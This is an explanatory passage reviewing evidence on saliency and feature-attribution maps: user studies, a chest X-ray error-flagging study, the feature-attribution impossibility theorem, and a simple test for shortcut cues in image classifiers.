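Many maps are for people who make the decision themselves with the model's help. In a randomised trial, Chu, Roy and Andreas (2020), in *Are Visual Explanations Useful?*, asked people to guess a person's age from a photograph. Seeing the model's prediction made them more accurate. Adding a map did not significantly change their accuracy or trust, even when the map was random. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, found maps no more useful than similar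 training images. On the hard task of telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the model alone.

*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviews 68 user studies of relevance maps for images. Some studies found that maps helped, but many found no effect or even worse performance. Benefits were more common when people had to judge the model than when they had to classify the image themselves. Maps mostly helped people judge the model when it was wrong, and mostly helped them classify images when the model was right. The choice of map method made surprisingly little difference.

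In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who could see and correct the concepts a model had detected were 75% accurate, and those who also had maps were 81.7% accurate. This is encouraging, but the sample was too small to rule out chance (*p* = 0.09).

Asking people whether they like a map can't replace such tests. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, 65 graduate students rated whether a gradient map gave enough information and made them trust the classification. Those ratings measure plausibility. Müller notes that maps have often raised people's trust without improving their performance.

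There seems to be no published user study of Attention Rollout. The results for gradient maps don't transfer to it, because a person trying to predict the model's answer would see the same map whichever answer it was meant to explain.

### Can a map flag a wrong prediction?

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested whether a strange map can warn doctors about a particular mistake, using 303,768 decisions from each of two models, a convolutional network and a vision transformer. They trained both models on X-rays from one American hospital and also tested them on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were wrong, so a reliable warning would have been valuable.

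They used Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP, not the three methods covered here. For each map, they measured how strongly the relevance concentrated on the chest, and tested whether correct findings scored higher than wrong ones. A random score would rank a correct finding above a wrong one 50% of the time. At the training hospital, the Grad-CAM score did so 48% of the time for the convolutional network and 52% for the transformer. The model's confidence, measured as the distance between the logit and the decision threshold, did so 65% and 66% of the time.

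Adding the map score to a confidence-based detector did not meaningfully improve it anywhere, and in Hanoi it made the convolutional network's detector worse. At the training hospital, maps concentrated on the chest were associated with slightly more errors after accounting for confidence, but in Hanoi they were associated with fewer, so the rule the detector had learned was wrong there.

In the Hanoi results, 57% of the convolutional network's reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most chest-centred maps reduced it to 50%. A radiologist might notice things in a map that a single number doesn't capture. But a model can use the heart region and still misjudge the heart's size, and a map centred in the right place would not show this error.

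### What the impossibility theorem covers

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that some methods can't reliably answer questions such as "would raising this feature raise the score?" The theorem concerns methods with two properties:

- Completeness: the values add up to the difference between the score at the input and the average score over a baseline.
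- Linearity: if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's value depends only on its own function.

Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input, that the baseline includes values outside the range in question, and that the model could be any function in a sufficiently rich class, such as ordinary ReLU networks.

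Under these assumptions, any rule for answering the question from the map alone satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is the rule's worst-case chance of detecting a behaviour in models that have it, and specificity is its worst-case chance of correctly reporting that a model lacks it. If a rule detects the behaviour at least 80% of the time, then for some models without the behaviour it reports the absence at most 20% of the time, which is no better than guessing at random.

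Two models with one input show why. Let the baseline be 0, the input be 1, and the scores be

*S*_A = |*x* − 0.5| − 0.5 and *S*_B = 0.5 − |*x* − 0.5|

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and at the input, so by completeness both models get an attribution of 0. Yet raising *x* slightly above 1 raises *S*_A and lowers *S*_B. The attribution depends on the score along the path from the baseline, and a flexible model's score can take any values away from the input without changing the model's behaviour near it.

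The theorem covers none of the three methods in their standard form. The gradient is +1 for *S*_A and −1 for *S*_B, which is the correct answer to the question. It isn't complete, because slopes don't add up to a difference in score. The same goes for SmoothGrad. Bilodeau and colleagues treat both as local methods outside the theorem. They don't discuss Attention Rollout, but its values add up to one whatever the model's score is, so it isn't complete either.

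Methods outside the theorem can still fail. The researchers proved that the gradient always shows whether a score responds to a feature if the change is small enough, but deleting a hospital tag is not a small change. In experiments, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the maps predicted the effect. The gradient and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better than guessing on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on three image datasets. The image results fit the earlier evidence that single-pixel values are unreliable, but they don't show whether a whole bright region matters, because the experiments didn't test that.

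A newer paper, *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), gives a computer-checked proof that when features carry the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models and complete at once. "Complete" has a different meaning here, roughly that the ranking leaves no ties. If a tag appears on every X-ray of a sick patient, one training run may produce a model that relies on the tag and the next a model that relies on the disease. A faithful ranking has to change with the model, so a map that shows no fault in last year's version doesn't show that this year's version is free of faults.

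### When a map has exposed a fault

The husky and wolf classifier is the standard example of using maps to find a fault. Colin and colleagues report that an earlier study found explanations helped people notice that such a model relied on the background, and that their own stricter test confirmed it. The bird and dog maps also highlighted the planted backgrounds. In text, Bastings and colleagues found that the gradient norm on BERT ranked planted shortcut tokens near the top.

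In all these cases, the cue was visible and lay in a different part of the input from what the model should have used. The cue was also present in the inputs that people examined. Adebayo and colleagues add that the map must be for the class the cue points to. If the tag signals "pre-puberty", a map for another class may not show it. Attention Rollout can't meet this condition, though it might still show that a lot of attention reaches the tag.

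Once someone suspects a particular cue, testing it directly is more reliable than looking at more maps. A map is most useful for suggesting what to test:

1. Make maps for several dozen inputs that the model assigns to the same class, and look for a bright area that keeps appearing away from the object.
2. Remove the suspected cue from inputs that contain it, and add it to inputs from other classes. Record how often the prediction changes.
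3. Make a similar change that should not matter, such as adding a different tag of the same size, and compare the results.

The second step is essentially the test the 2022 study used to decide which of its models were faulty. It needs only two forward passes per image and works for a blurred background as well as for a tag.
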